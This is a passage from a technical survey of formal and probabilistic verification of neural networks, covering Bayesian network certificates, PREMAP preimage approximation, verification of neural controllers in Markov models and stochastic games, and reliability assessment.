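| 1 layer of 512 | 0.025 | 10.0% | 35.0% | 37.3% |
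| 2 layers of 50 | 0.01 | 58.6% | 67.3% | 71.8% |
| 2 layers of 512 | 0.001 | 22.0% | 22.0% | 26.1% |
| 2 layers of 1,024 | 0.001 | 0% | 0% | 0% |

The weights of the network with two layers of 50 neurons have standard deviations of about 0.001, a hundred times those of the 2020 networks. For most networks, a gap remains between the certified value and an estimate from sampled networks. Batten and colleagues describe all methods of this kind as extremely sensitive to the number of parameters. Adding boxes helps little in high dimensions, so the method depends on finding single large boxes. Bound propagation also becomes less precise as networks grow.

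### Averaging one layer at a time

A program that only has to certify the averaged decision doesn't need boxes of weights. Adams, Patanè and colleagues (2023), in *BNN-DP*, treat the network as a random process in which each layer is a time step. They work backwards from the output, as in dynamic programming, a standard method for solving Markov decision processes. Let $V_k(z)$ be the average final output if the values at layer $k$ are $z$. Then

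$$V_{k-1}(z) = \mathbb{E}_{W}\big[V_k(\phi(Wz))\big],$$

where $W$ contains the random weights between the two layers and $\phi$ is the ReLU function (the formula omits biases). The last function in this sequence, $V_0(x)$, is the averaged output for input $x$.

If the weighted sum entering a single ReLU neuron is normal with mean $m$ and standard deviation $s$, the neuron's average output is exactly $m\,\Phi(m/s) + s\,\varphi(m/s)$, where $\varphi$ is the bell curve. In the one-weight example with a ReLU added, $m = x$ and $s = 0.5x$, so the average is $1.004x$ and lies between 1.004 and 1.205. With several layers, the functions $V_k$ become too complicated for exact formulas, so BNN-DP bounds them above and below with piecewise-linear functions.

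Adams and colleagues compared BNN-DP with a 2021 method by Berrada and others, which cuts off each weight's distribution at a chosen number of standard deviations and considers the worst combination of the remaining weight values. The cut excludes most of the posterior. For a network with two hidden layers of 48 neurons, a cut at three standard deviations leaves 0.1% of it. The table shows the average size of the pixel changes against which each method could certify the decision on MNIST digits.

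| Network | BNN-DP, whole posterior | Rival method, cut at 3 standard deviations |
|---|---|---|
| 1 layer of 64 | 0.0150 | 0.0102 |
| 1 layer of 512 | 0.0131 | 0.0073 |
| 2 layers of 256 | 0.0049 | 0.0023 |
| 3 layers of 64 | 0.0032 | 0.0016 |

BNN-DP certified larger changes than its rival even though it covers the whole posterior, but the changes are small. Adjacent levels of a 256-level pixel differ by 0.0039, and the certified change for three layers is smaller than that. For small convolutional networks, the rival certified somewhat larger changes, but it took several minutes instead of a few seconds, and the rival's results cover only part of the posterior.

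The difference was much greater on regression, where a narrower certified output range is better. For a robot-arm model with two layers of 256 neurons, the average width was 0.97 with BNN-DP and 2,716 with the competing method. With three layers, BNN-DP's average width rose to 69.

### Training for a certificate

Another approach is to train the network to be easier to certify. *Bayesian Inference with Certifiable Adversarial Robustness* (Wicker, Chen and colleagues, 2021) changes the likelihood, the part of Bayes' rule that measures how well a set of weights explains the data. The new likelihood also accounts for the worst prediction in a ball around each training image, using a bound computed by bound propagation. Weights that fit the training images but fail on nearby inputs therefore get lower posterior probability. Wicker and colleagues report certifiably robust networks for MNIST, Fashion-MNIST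 and CIFAR-10.

Robust training can greatly reduce accuracy. In the 2023 traffic-sign experiment, the network was 98% accurate with ordinary training, but the program could not certify any image. With robust training, accuracy was 72%, which is low for a task with only two classes.

The 2025 paper *Generalization Certificates for Adversarially Robust Bayesian Linear Regression* applies a similar idea to simpler models. It obtains its robust posterior by replacing the usual loss with the worst-case loss under attack. The attack strength can differ between training and evaluation.

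### Are Bayesian networks inherently robust?

While the group was developing these certificates, several members argued that Bayesian neural networks resist some attacks without special training. Carbone, Wicker and colleagues made this claim in *Robustness of Bayesian Neural Networks to Gradient-Based Attacks* (2020), and *On the Robustness of Bayesian Neural Networks to Adversarial Attacks* (2022) extended it. The theory assumes unlimited data, infinitely wide networks and perfect training.

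The argument is about directions in which the data do not vary. Natural images occupy a thin surface within the space of all possible pixel values. Training determines how the network behaves on this surface but not how its output changes as an input leaves it. Suppose the network is $f(x_1,x_2) = x_1 + v x_2$ and $x_2$ is zero in all the training data. The data then contain no information about $v$, so if positive and negative values were equally likely before training, they still are. A single network with $v=3$ is vulnerable, because lowering $x_2$ by 0.2 lowers its output by 0.6. But the slope in $x_2$, averaged over the possible values of $v$, is zero, so an attacker cannot use the averaged network's gradient to choose which way to change $x_2$.

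A zero gradient does not rule out adversarial examples. For example, the function $1 - 10x_2^2$ has zero slope at $x_2=0$ but falls to 0.6 at $x_2=0.2$. The theorem therefore concerns one type of attack and does not establish a safe distance around an image.

Carbone and colleagues also reported experiments in which finite networks resisted gradient attacks. *Attacking Bayes* (Feng, Rudner and colleagues, 2024) reports errors in the code that weakened those attacks. The program averaged the gradients of the individual networks' losses instead of taking the gradient of the averaged prediction's loss. Very large scores caused numerical overflow, which set many gradients to zero. The program also applied softmax twice. Softmax turns scores into probabilities, and with ten classes a second application reduces complete certainty to a probability of only 0.23, which distorts the gradient.

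The table shows accuracy on attacked MNIST digits before and after Feng and colleagues corrected these errors. Projected gradient descent (PGD) takes many small gradient steps, while FGSM takes one large step.

| Posterior | Attack | Published accuracy | Corrected accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| HMC | FGSM | 96.0% | 11.6% |
| HMC | PGD | 97.0% | 2.2% |
| Variational | FGSM | 93.6% | 51.5% |
| Variational | PGD | 93.8% | 0.07% |

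Feng and colleagues then trained their own networks. The figures below are for convolutional networks, with changes of up to 0.3 per pixel on MNIST and 0.1 on Fashion-MNIST.

| Network | MNIST, original | MNIST, under PGD | Fashion-MNIST, original | Fashion-MNIST, under PGD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HMC | 99.3% | 0.6% | 92.3% | 6.7% |
| Monte Carlo dropout | 99.4% | 0.5% | 93.0% | 5.4% |
| Variational | 99.2% | 0.6% | 92.6% | 5.5% |
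| Ordinary | 99.3% | 1.1% | 92.3% | 8.0% |

The Bayesian networks were no more robust than the ordinary one, even when the changes were smaller. According to Feng and colleagues, Arno Blaas, first author on the Oxford paper on Gaussian process classification, had already in 2021 found no difference between HMC and an ordinary network.

Feng and colleagues show that the theory for the infinite limit does not predict how trained networks of ordinary size behave, though they do not dispute it for the limit itself. Their results are also consistent with the certificates, which cover individual images and usually much smaller changes.

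A Bayesian neural network could still be useful if it were uncertain about adversarial examples, because a system could then reject them. Feng and colleagues tested this on sets in which half the images were adversarial. On their measure, a perfect detector scores 87.5%, random rejection scores 50%, and a detector that always rejects the normal images first scores 12.5%. Against an attack that also targets the uncertainty, HMC scored 60% on MNIST and 41% on Fashion-MNIST. The other three approximations scored between 17% and 29%, so they tended to reject normal images before adversarial ones.

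## PREMAP: measuring the share of inputs that satisfy a property

PREMAP, a later program from the Oxford group, works on ordinary networks with fixed weights. It measures the share of inputs that satisfy a property, whereas the Bayesian certificates measure a share of the plausible weights.

Most verifiers take a region of inputs and bound the outputs it can produce. In *Provable Preimage Under-Approximation for Neural Networks*, Zhang, Wang and Kwiatkowska (2023) instead start from a set of acceptable outputs, such as those in which a controller's "push left" score is the highest, and look for the inputs that produce them, called the preimage. *PREMAP* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2024) improved the program and gave it its name. *Efficient Preimage Approximation for Neural Network Certification* (Björklund, Zaitsev and colleagues, 2025) describes the newest version, PREMAP2.

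If a region contains even one bad input, an ordinary verifier can only report that the region is unsafe. The preimage shows where the good inputs are and how much of the region they fill. PREMAP can therefore check a quantitative property, which requires good inputs to fill at least a given share of the region's volume.

Computing the preimage exactly requires handling every combination of active and inactive neurons separately. Marzari, Bicego and colleagues (2025) note in *On the Probabilistic Learnability of Compact Neural Network Preimage Bounds* that the problem is #P-hard, meaning it is at least as hard as counting all the solutions of a logical formula. PREMAP instead computes an under-approximation, which contains only inputs that satisfy the property, and an over-approximation, which contains all of them.

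### From a linear bound to a set of good inputs

Let $g(x)$ be a score that is zero or more when the output is acceptable. Bound propagation gives a linear function that is never above $g$ in the input region. An ordinary verifier computes the lowest value of this function, and if that is negative, it cannot prove the region safe. PREMAP instead finds the inputs where the function is zero or more, all of which are guaranteed to give acceptable outputs. If there are several requirements, such as scoring higher than each of three rival classes, each gives a linear inequality. Together the inequalities define a polytope, a region with flat sides.

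For example, suppose the inputs are uniform on the unit square and the property is $x_1 + x_2 \ge 0.5$. It fails only on a triangle of area $0.5^2/2 = 0.125$, so the true share is 87.5%. A small network can compute the score from $h = x_1 + x_2 - 0.5$ with two ReLU neurons:

$$z_1 = \mathrm{ReLU}(h), \qquad z_2 = \mathrm{ReLU}(-h), \qquad g = z_1 - z_2.$$

The output always equals $h$, but bound propagation treats the two neurons separately and loses this fact. On the square, $h$ lies between −0.5 and 1.5. The upper line for $z_2$ is $0.375 - 0.25h$. The lower line for $z_1$ can be $\alpha h$ for any $\alpha$ between 0 and 1. So

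$$g \ge (\alpha + 0.25)\,h - 0.375.$$

With $\alpha = 1$, the right-hand side is at least zero when $x_1 + x_2 \ge 0.8$, which proves 68% of the square good. With $\alpha = 0.5$ it proves 50%, and with $\alpha = 0$ it proves only a single corner. An ordinary verifier would use $\alpha = 0$ because that gives the highest worst-case bound. PREMAP instead adjusts $\alpha$ to make the polytope as large as possible. It estimates the volume from random points, using a smoothed count so that it can adjust $\alpha$ by following a gradient.

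For the over-approximation, PREMAP computes an upper bound on $g$ and removes the inputs where that bound is negative, because they certainly violate the property. In the example this leaves 95.9% of the square, so the true share is between 68% and 95.9%.

### Splitting the region

Cutting the square at $x_1 = 0.5$ narrows this range. In the right half, $h$ is never negative, so both neurons are settled and the whole half is good. In the left half, $h$ has a smaller range than before, so the lines fit better and the bound proves that every input with $x_1 + x_2 \ge 0.75$ is good. These inputs cover a quarter of the square, which brings the proven share to 75%. Only boxes that the line $x_1 + x_2 = 0.5$ crosses need further cuts.

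| Boxes | Share proven good | Share not proven bad |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 68.0% | 95.9% |
| 2 | 75.0% | 95.5% |
| 3 | 80.6% | 94.4% |
| 6 | 84.0% | 91.0% |
| 12 | 85.8% | 89.2% |

From three boxes onwards, cutting each crossed box into quarters halves the remaining error. The slanted edges of the polytopes help, since counting only boxes that are good throughout would give 84.4% with 12 boxes. The pieces never overlap, so PREMAP can add their volumes. The user can stop the algorithm at any time and still have a valid set of good inputs.

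PREMAP always splits the piece with the largest estimated gap between the polytope and the preimage. For a network with few inputs, it tries a split along each input and keeps the most useful one. An image has too many inputs for this, so PREMAP splits on the sign of a neuron instead. In the example, fixing the signs of both neurons gives exactly 87.5%. Zhang and colleagues prove that this kind of splitting eventually determines whether any quantitative property of a ReLU network holds, though it may take exponentially many pieces.

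The original PREMAP splits on the neuron that divides its sample points most evenly. Björklund and colleagues found this a poor rule. PREMAP2 favours neurons whose straight-line bounds lose the most precision, and draws new sample points when a piece has too few left.

### Proven inputs and estimated volumes

Each polytope contains only inputs that satisfy the property, regardless of sampling error. The program uses random points to estimate how much of the region the polytopes fill, because exact volumes take a lot of computation even with a moderate number of input dimensions.

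In the 2023 version, Zhang and colleagues state that such estimates cannot provide a sound guarantee, so their program computes the exact volume once the estimate reaches the required share. The algorithm in the later PREMAP paper omits this step and accepts the property on the estimate alone, although its soundness proof still refers to the exact volume. PREMAP2 also estimates the volumes but adds confidence intervals, which it computes by repeatedly resampling its own points to see how much the result varies. With 2,000 points, the 90% intervals were less than one percentage point wide for most tasks. Björklund and colleagues checked the intervals against the program's ordinary estimates, not against known volumes.

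### Controllers

Zhang and colleagues compared PREMAP with an exact method on two tasks whose networks have only about 20 hidden neurons. The network in the first task assigns a car to one of four parking areas, and those in the second advise pilots on avoiding a collision. The target for PREMAP was to prove that inputs covering at least 90% of the preimage satisfy the property, or to find an over-approximation at most 10% larger than the preimage.

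| Task | Exact method | PREMAP, under-approximation | PREMAP, over-approximation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Parking | 53 minutes, 13 polytopes | 1.1 s, 4 polytopes, 94.5% of the preimage | 1.1 s, 4 polytopes, 108.1% |
| Collision avoidance | 1 h 46 min, 131 polytopes | 10.8 s, 15 polytopes, 90.8% | 1.0 s, 1 polytope, 104.1% |

PREMAP was hundreds of times faster or more, but gave only a partial answer. It also proved a quantitative property of a collision avoidance network. One aircraft is climbing and the other descending, and the correct advice is "clear of conflict". In 5.6 seconds, PREMAP used six polytopes to prove the network's advice correct on 90.8% of the region, a figure confirmed with exact volumes in the 2023 paper. The advice may also be correct on the other 9.2%, which PREMAP left undecided.

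The exact method cannot handle larger controllers, such as three with two hidden layers of 64 or 256 neurons. One balances a pole on a cart, one lands a spacecraft on the moon, and one steers an aircraft back into formation. The table shows how much of the preimage each program proved good, with a target of 75%. The first column comes from Zhang and colleagues, and the other two, which had a ten-minute limit, come from Björklund and colleagues.

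| Controller | PREMAP, splitting inputs | PREMAP, splitting neurons | PREMAP2, splitting neurons |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pole on a cart | 75.5% in 31 s | 26.6% in 600 s | 77.6% in 21 s |
| Moon lander | 75.1% in 76 s | 48.8% in 600 s | 75.0% in 30 s |
| Formation flight | 75.1% in 183 s | 0% in 600 s | 46.5% in 596 s |

PREMAP2 performs much better than PREMAP when both split neurons. But on formation flight, which has eight inputs, PREMAP did better by splitting inputs, so the choice of what to split can matter more than the choice of version.

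The closest competing method, INVPROP, originally computed only over-approximations. On the parking task, these were slightly tighter than PREMAP's and took less time to compute. An updated version also computes under-approximations, but on a moon lander task it needed 325 seconds and 256 polytopes to reach about the same coverage as PREMAP reached in 8 seconds with 12 polytopes.

### Patch attacks and whole images

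In a patch attack, the attacker can change a small part of an image in any way, for example with a sticker on a traffic sign. On an MNIST digit, PREMAP found in under three seconds that, judging by its samples, no 3-by-3 patch in the centre could change the answer. For a 4-by-4 patch, it covered only 42.7% of the preimage after more than eight minutes. Patches in the corner were easier, and for a 7-by-7 patch there it covered 86.1% in six seconds.

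Björklund and colleagues tested traffic-sign classifiers with randomly placed patches from 3 by 3 to 6 by 6 pixels. The classifiers included convolutional networks, which have far more neurons to split. ProbSpec, a rival program, splits only inputs. The table shows how often each program proved 90% of the preimage good within ten minutes.

| Network | PREMAP | PREMAP2 | ProbSpec |
|---|---|---|---|
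| Fully connected | 50% | 85% | 29% |
| Convolutional | 36% | 70% | 13% |

These successes do not rule out an attack. If 90% of patches are provably harmless, an attacker can still look for a harmful one among the rest.

The same problem is worse when every pixel can change. For one digit and changes of up to 0.04 per pixel, the leading robustness verifier α,β-CROWN ran out of time without an answer. PREMAP covered 100% of the region, up to sampling error, with two polytopes in three seconds. With changes of up to 0.09, it still proved the property for about 75% of the preimage in six minutes. However, volume in 784 dimensions is a poor measure of safety from attack. The images in which no pixel changes by more than 0.08 make up only $(8/9)^{784}$, or about $10^{-40}$, of the region with changes of up to 0.09. Even if the network misclassified all of them, the measured share would hardly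 change. A high share is therefore useful evidence about random disturbances, but protection against an attacker requires the exact guarantee.

### When the share becomes a probability

PREMAP has features of both exact and probabilistic verification. The network is deterministic, and so is the proof that each polytope contains only good inputs. The share becomes a probability only when the inputs have a distribution. In the example, the share would fall from 87.5% to 75% if half the inputs were spread evenly over the lower-left quarter of the square and half over the rest, even though the same inputs would be good.

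Kwiatkowska's course *Probabilistic Verification for Neural Networks*, for a January 2026 school in Portugal, starts with preimages and ends with Bayesian neural networks. The word "probabilistic" also applies to preimages when the inputs have a probability distribution.

PREMAP2 lets users supply an input distribution by giving each sample point a weight. Björklund and colleagues used this, with a model of the population as the distribution, to test whether networks that predict who has a high income treat men and women alike. The smaller network has two hidden neurons, and splitting both made the preimage exact. PREMAP2 estimated the share of women with a predicted high income at 58.4%, but the estimate still varied by about 2.6 points between runs. ProbSpec put the share between 56.4% and 57.4% on every run. The difference is probably due to sampling, because few of PREMAP2's uniformly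 drawn points carried much weight.

For a larger network, Björklund and colleagues conclude that the gap between men and women always exceeds their limit of 0.15, or 15 percentage points. Their average bounds do not support this, because an upper bound of 53.2% for women and a lower bound of 66.9% for men guarantee a gap of only 13.7 points.

Marzari and colleagues accept a probabilistic guarantee instead of requiring every certified input to be good. They argue that methods like PREMAP cannot scale with that requirement and have to check their coverage by sampling anyway. Their program, RF-ProVe, uses decision trees to propose boxes and tests random inputs in each one. It keeps a box if all $n = \ln\delta / \ln R$ inputs are good, which shows with confidence $1-\delta$ that at least a share $R$ of the box is good. For 99% of a box at 99.9% confidence, 688 inputs are enough. The remaining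 1% may be bad and could lie anywhere in the box, whereas a PREMAP polytope contains only good inputs.

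## Neural networks inside Markov models and stochastic games

PREMAP and the verifiers before it analyse one output of a network at a time. A controller produces an output at every step, and each output affects later inputs, so its users need to know how likely the whole system is to fail over a period of time. PRISM computes this probability for models with a finite number of states. Applying it to a neural controller means replacing a continuous range of positions and speeds with a finite model, without underestimating the risk.

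### From a controller to a Markov decision process

In *Probabilistic Guarantees for Safe Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Bacci and Parker (2020) used a program called MOSAIC to analyze neural networks trained by trial and error to choose actions. The networks always choose the same action in the same state, so the only randomness comes from faults in the machinery. In the experiments, each action had a 20% chance of happening twice. The user supplies the network, the fault probabilities, a formula for the effect of each action and a set of failure states. MOSAIC then computes an upper bound on the probability of reaching a failure state within a fixed number of steps from any starting state in a given region.

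For example, suppose a cart is on a platform with an edge at position 4. The network sends the cart right if its position is below 2.2, and left otherwise. Each action moves the cart by 1, or by 2 if a fault occurs, which has probability 0.2. The cart starts somewhere between 1 and 3 (not including 3), and the question is how likely it is to fall off within two steps.

The network's choice changes at 2.2, so the starting range must be split there. MOSAIC finds such boundaries with bound propagation, halving any region where the bounds don't determine the choice. Carts between 1 and 2.2 move right. With probability 0.8 they end up between 2 and 3.2, and with probability 0.2 between 3 and 4.2. Part of the second range is over the edge, so MOSAIC counts all of it as a failure.

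In the second step, carts between 2 and 2.2 move right again and fall off if the fault occurs, while those between 2.2 and 3.2 turn back and are safe. The finite model does not record where in the range the cart is, so MOSAIC represents the position as a choice in a Markov decision process, and PRISM uses the worst choice. The bound is $0.2 + 0.8 \cdot 0.2 = 0.36$.

No cart actually runs this risk. A cart that could fall at the first step must start at 2 or above, and a normal move takes it to 3 or above, where the network turns it back. Two more cuts, at 1.2 and 2, remove the error.

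| Starting position | After a single move (probability 0.8) | After a double move (probability 0.2) | Risk over two steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 to 1.2 | 2 to 2.2, then a 0.2 risk of falling | 3 to 3.2, safe | 0.16 |
| 1.2 to 2 | 2.2 to 3, safe | 3.2 to 4, safe | 0 |
| 2 to 2.2 | 3 to 3.2, safe | 4 to 4.2, falls | 0.2 |
| 2.2 to 3 | 1.2 to 2, safe | 0.2 to 1, safe | 0 |

The bound is now 0.2. A requirement that the risk be below 0.25 could be proved with the second model but not with the first. Bacci and Parker prove that the bound is never too low, however coarse the regions are.

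They tested networks with three layers of 64 neurons on two standard problems: keeping a pendulum upright, which has two variables (angle and speed), and balancing a pole on a moving cart, which has four. MOSAIC could analyse seven steps ahead, although the training runs lasted up to 1,000 steps. The pendulum model had about 160,000 abstract states at first and 225,000 after 50 rounds of refinement, and took roughly 50 minutes. The pole model had up to 75,000 states and took about 30 minutes.

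The number of regions grows quickly because each region can split into several pieces, and each piece has several possible outcomes. With three pieces and two outcomes per piece, each region has six successors, so a single region leads to about 280,000 regions at the seventh step.

### Controllers that choose at random

Some controllers deliberately randomize their actions, for instance to be less predictable to an opponent. The network gives a probability for each action, and these probabilities vary across the states in a region. *Verified Probabilistic Policies for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Bacci and Parker, 2022) handles this variation with an interval Markov decision process, in which each transition has a range of probabilities instead of a single value. An extension of PRISM computes the highest failure probability that the ranges allow.

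Wide ranges soon make the result useless. If the probability of a fatal action is between 0.1 and 0.3 at every step, the risk over seven steps is anywhere from 52% to 92%. The program therefore keeps splitting regions until every range is narrower than a chosen limit. It decides where to cut by sampling 1,000 points, but it computes the ranges with an exact solver, which finds the lowest and highest score the network can give each action in the region.

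Softmax gives an action its highest probability when its own score is highest and its rivals' scores are lowest. If two actions both score between −3 and −2, the highest probability is $e^{-2}/(e^{-2}+e^{-3}) = 0.73$. The formula printed in the paper replaces the rival's lowest score with 1 minus that score, which is 4 here and gives a probability of 0.002. This is presumably a misprint, because an upper bound calculated that way could be far too low.

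Bacci and Parker tested three controllers with two hidden layers of 32 or 64 neurons. Their tasks were to keep a ball bouncing, keep a car behind the one in front, and balance a pendulum. The table shows some of the results. "Merging" means replacing a region with a larger one that the program has already explored, and octagons are regions that can also have diagonal edges.

| Controller | Steps | Regions | Widest range allowed | Abstract states | Bound on failure | Time |
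|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ball | 20 | boxes, merging | 0.1 | 7,796 | 63% | 30 min |
| Ball | 20 | octagons, merging | 0.1 | 6,273 | 0% | 33 min |
| Car | 7 | boxes, merging | 0.5 | 3,776 | 62% | 29 min |
| Car | 7 | octagons, merging | 0.5 | 3,063 | 12% | 30 min |
| Car | 7 | octagons | 0.33 | 16,899 | 3.1% | 152 min |
| Pendulum | 6 | boxes, merging | 0.5 | 14,726 | 5.7% | 71 min |

The three results for the car address the same question about the same controller. Its true risk is at most 3.1%, so the bound of 62% came almost entirely from the coarse regions. The method gives only an upper bound on the risk, so a controller with a high bound may still be safe.

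The numbers of steps are typically the largest that the program could handle within three hours. It spent most of that time building the model rather than solving it. This is expected, since PRISM has solved models with billions of states, whereas building the model here requires solving several optimisation problems about the network for every region. In 2021, Bacci, Parker and Mirco Giacobbe had also verified neural controllers over an unlimited number of steps, but only for safety properties that involve no probabilities.

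### PRISM-games and neural perception

PRISM-games extends these calculations to several decision-makers. In 2020, version 3.0 added games in which players move simultaneously, models that include timing, and equilibria. An equilibrium is a combination of strategies in which no player can do better by changing only their own strategy. PRISM-games' developers have since published methods for equilibria with more than two players and for correlated equilibria, in which a shared signal coordinates the players.

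Work in 2026 has turned to uncertainty about the game itself. *Robust Verification of Concurrent Stochastic Games* (January 2026) concerns games whose probabilities are not known exactly, and *Robust PAC Learning of Concurrent Stochastic Games* (September 2026) concerns learning such games from samples. The interval models for random controllers deal with similar uncertainty for a single decision-maker, so the methods for games might eventually help verify several interacting neural controllers.

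Verification tools for games with simultaneous moves mostly assume a finite number of states. Yan, Santos and colleagues (2022), in *Strategy Synthesis for Zero-Sum Neuro-Symbolic Concurrent Stochastic Games*, allow the environment to be continuous. Each agent observes it through a neural classifier, which reduces the exact state to one of a few labels, called percepts. Ordinary rules, rather than a network, determine how the agents can act. The agents represent real decision-makers such as vehicles, unlike the players in DeepGame, who alter a picture to search for adversarial examples.

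A ReLU classifier divides the environment into a finite number of regions with flat sides, and every state in a region gives the same percept. These are the exact preimages that PREMAP approximates. Yan and colleagues use them as the starting point for value iteration, which repeatedly improves an estimate of how much the first agent can win from each state:

1. Split the regions until all states in a region have the same reward and, for each pair of actions, lead to the same regions.
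2. Pick one state from each region.
3. For each pair of actions, add the immediate reward to the discounted value of the regions that follow.
4. Solve the resulting one-step game and give its value to the whole region.

The fourth step usually requires random choices because the agents move at the same time. Suppose a car and its opponent each choose left or right. The car gets 0 if they choose the same side, 100 if it goes left and its opponent goes right, and 60 if it goes right and its opponent goes left. If the car always went left, its opponent would too, and the car would get nothing. If it goes left with probability $p$, its expected payoff is $60(1-p)$ when its opponent goes left and $100p$ when its opponent goes right. These are equal at $p = 0.375$, which guarantees the car 37.5 on average.

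The case study is set in a square car park with sides of length 4, where one car tries to reach a parking space and another tries to crash into it. The classifier assigns each position to one of 16 cells, and the cars move 0.5 units at a time. Value iteration converged after 46 rounds and 3,825 seconds. It produced an 8-by-8 grid for each car, which makes 4,096 regions for each of the two parking spaces the first car might be aiming for. The classifier's cells are one unit wide, so a step of 0.5 means each cell must be halved in both directions. After that, every step leads from one grid square to another, so no more cuts are needed.

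The classifier in this timed run was a linear model with straight, evenly spaced boundaries, not a neural network. Yan and colleagues also describe a neural network version with 10 hidden neurons and show its regions, but they do not report a run with it. Its boundaries are irregular, so their shifted copies would rarely coincide, and there would probably be many more regions.

The strategies also reflect the program's objective, in which rewards lose 40% of their value with each step of delay. In one corner where a crash is unavoidable, the first car's best strategy is to drive away from its space, because a later crash counts for less.

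### When an agent sees only its percepts

The 2022 method lets a strategy depend on the exact state of the game, even though a real agent would know only its classifier's output. *Partially Observable Stochastic Games with Neural Perception Mechanisms* (Yan, Santos and colleagues, 2023) removes this advantage for one of the agents, which has to act on a belief, a probability distribution over the states the environment might be in. Its opponent still sees everything, which suits a worst-case analysis. This also avoids an endless chain of beliefs about beliefs, because the opponent can work out what the first agent believes.

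The program computes lower and upper bounds on the value of the game that are valid even if it stops early. For the lower bound, it collects plans whose guaranteed value it knows in each region. A plan worth at least 5 in one region and 3 in another is worth at least 4 to an agent who considers the two equally likely. For the upper bound, it uses the fact that uncertainty never helps the agent. If the agent can get at most 10 with one belief and at most 6 with another, it can get at most 8 with an even mixture. The program keeps exploring the beliefs where the bounds are furthest apart, and Yan and colleagues prove that the gap eventually falls below any chosen tolerance. The theorem assumes that the game has a well-defined value, which some games with continuous states lack.

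In the first case study, a pursuer chases an evader around a 3-by-3 grid. The pursuer learns its own cell from a network with one hidden layer of 14 neurons and does not see the evader. Each capture earns a reward of 100, discounted by the time it takes. In the second, a car approaches a pedestrian who may step into the road. The car's network was trained on real traffic data. It takes two successive positions of the pedestrian (four coordinates, not a camera image) and predicts whether the pedestrian is unlikely, likely or very likely to cross.

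| Game | Discount factor | Lower bound | Upper bound | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One pursuer | 0.7 | 5.1 | 9.2 | 15 min |
| One pursuer | 0.7 | 5.3 | 6.6 | 2 h |
| One pursuer | 0.9 | 22.4 | 58.9 | 2 h |
| One pursuer, less accurate network | 0.99 | 35.0 | 36.0 | 3 min |
| Two pursuers | 0.7 | 14.1 | 39.9 | 2 h |
| Car and pedestrian | 0.7 | 620.5 | 666.7 | 2 h |

Only the game with the less accurate network finished before the time limit, because fewer regions were reachable. The program slows as it runs, completing 169 rounds in the first 15 minutes of the one-pursuer game but only 95 more by the end of the two hours. With two pursuers, there are 64 combinations of actions at each step. The discount factor of 0.7 also keeps the problem short, since it reduces a reward seven steps away to 8% of its value.

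All the results in the table start from a belief containing a single exact state. When the initial belief contained two possible states, the bounds for one pursuer were 4.5 and 11.6 after two hours, a gap about five times as wide. For the car, 666.7 corresponds to never crashing. The program proved a value close to that, but not that the car can always avoid the pedestrian. In one scenario the network recognised the pedestrian's intention too late, and the program found no always-safe strategy.

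An opponent can exploit poor perception, as one simulation with the less accurate network shows. The network misidentified the pursuer's cell twice in a row. Because the pursuer's actions depend on the cell the network identifies, it left parts of the grid unvisited, and the evader went to one of them and stayed there. Testing the classifier alone would reveal its errors but not their effect on the game.

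Both game programs are Python prototypes rather than parts of PRISM-games. Yan and colleagues attribute the long running times partly to operations on polytopes and present the method as a baseline for faster methods. The same five researchers then wrote *HSVI-based Online Minimax Strategies for Partially Observable Stochastic Games with Neural Perception Mechanisms* (2024), which uses the same kind of game but computes the strategy during play.

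### When the network models the system

All this work requires equations for how the system moves. In *Certification of Iterative Predictions in Bayesian Neural Networks* (2021) and *Probabilistic Reach-Avoid for Bayesian Neural Networks* (2023), Wicker and others instead use a Bayesian neural network to learn the movement from data. They certify a reach-avoid property, which requires the system to reach a goal within $N$ steps and remain in safe states until then. Certificates for single predictions do not cover this property, because each predicted state becomes the input for the next prediction.

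The calculation runs backwards from the deadline, as PRISM's does for a Markov chain. Let $V_k(x)$ be the probability of success from state $x$ at step $k$. At the last step, $V_N(x)$ is 1 in the goal and 0 elsewhere. Before that,

$$V_k(x) = \mathbf 1_G(x) + \mathbf 1_S(x)\int V_{k+1}(x')\,p\big(x' \mid x, \pi_k(x), \mathcal D\big)\,dx',$$

where $G$ is the goal, $S$ the safe states outside it, $\pi_k(x)$ the controller's action and $\mathcal D$ the training data. $\mathbf 1_G(x)$ is 1 if $x$ is in $G$ and 0 otherwise, and $\mathbf 1_S$ works the same way. The distribution $p$ is the Bayesian network's prediction of the next state, averaged over its posterior.

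This integral generally has no exact formula, so the method divides the states into regions and computes a lower bound for each. Suppose there are two safe regions, near and far. From anywhere in the near region, the next state is in the goal with probability at least 0.8 and in the near region with probability at least 0.1. From anywhere in the far region, the next state is in the goal with probability at least 0.1 and in the near region with probability at least 0.7. The method counts the remaining probability as failure.

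| Steps left | Near region | Far region |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.8 | 0.1 |
| 2 | $0.8 + 0.1 \cdot 0.8 = 0.88$ | $0.1 + 0.7 \cdot 0.8 = 0.66$ |
| 3 | $0.8 + 0.1 \cdot 0.88 = 0.888$ | $0.1 + 0.7 \cdot 0.88 = 0.716$ |

A system that starts in the far region with three steps left therefore succeeds with probability at least 0.716, if the learned model is correct. Using more regions would give tighter bounds, but if the grid is equally fine in each direction, the number of regions grows exponentially with the number of state variables.

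The recursion also averages over the posterior at every step, as if the system drew new weights each time, but a real machine has fixed dynamics. Suppose a vehicle is waiting in a safe state, and weights with 90% of the posterior predict that it will enter the goal at the next step, while the other 10% predict that it will never move. If one set of weights is right throughout, the probability of success is 0.9 however long the vehicle waits. The recursion gives $1 - 0.1^3 = 0.999$ for three steps. A lower bound on the recursion's result can therefore be too high for a system with fixed but unknown dynamics.

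## Reliability assessment from operational profiles and conservative Bayesian inference

Reliability engineers usually estimate how often a system will fail in use from its record in realistic tests. This requires no equations for how the system moves and no access to a network's weights. For a system that acts only when called upon, such as the emergency shutdown system of a nuclear plant, the standard measure is the probability of failure on demand. The equivalent for a classifier is the probability $\lambda$ that it misclassifies the next input drawn from its operational profile, the distribution of inputs it receives in use.

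Xingyu Zhao studied this question for self-driving cars while at Heriot-Watt University, working with Kizito Salako and Lorenzo Strigini of City, University of London. By 2021, Zhao had joined the Liverpool group.

### The cost of testing alone

Suppose a system must fail on fewer than 1 in 1,000 demands. A system that fails at exactly that rate passes $n$ independent tests in a row with probability $0.999^n$. To claim the requirement with 99% confidence, this probability must be at most 1%, so

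$$n \ge \frac{\ln 0.01}{\ln 0.999} \approx 4{,}600.$$

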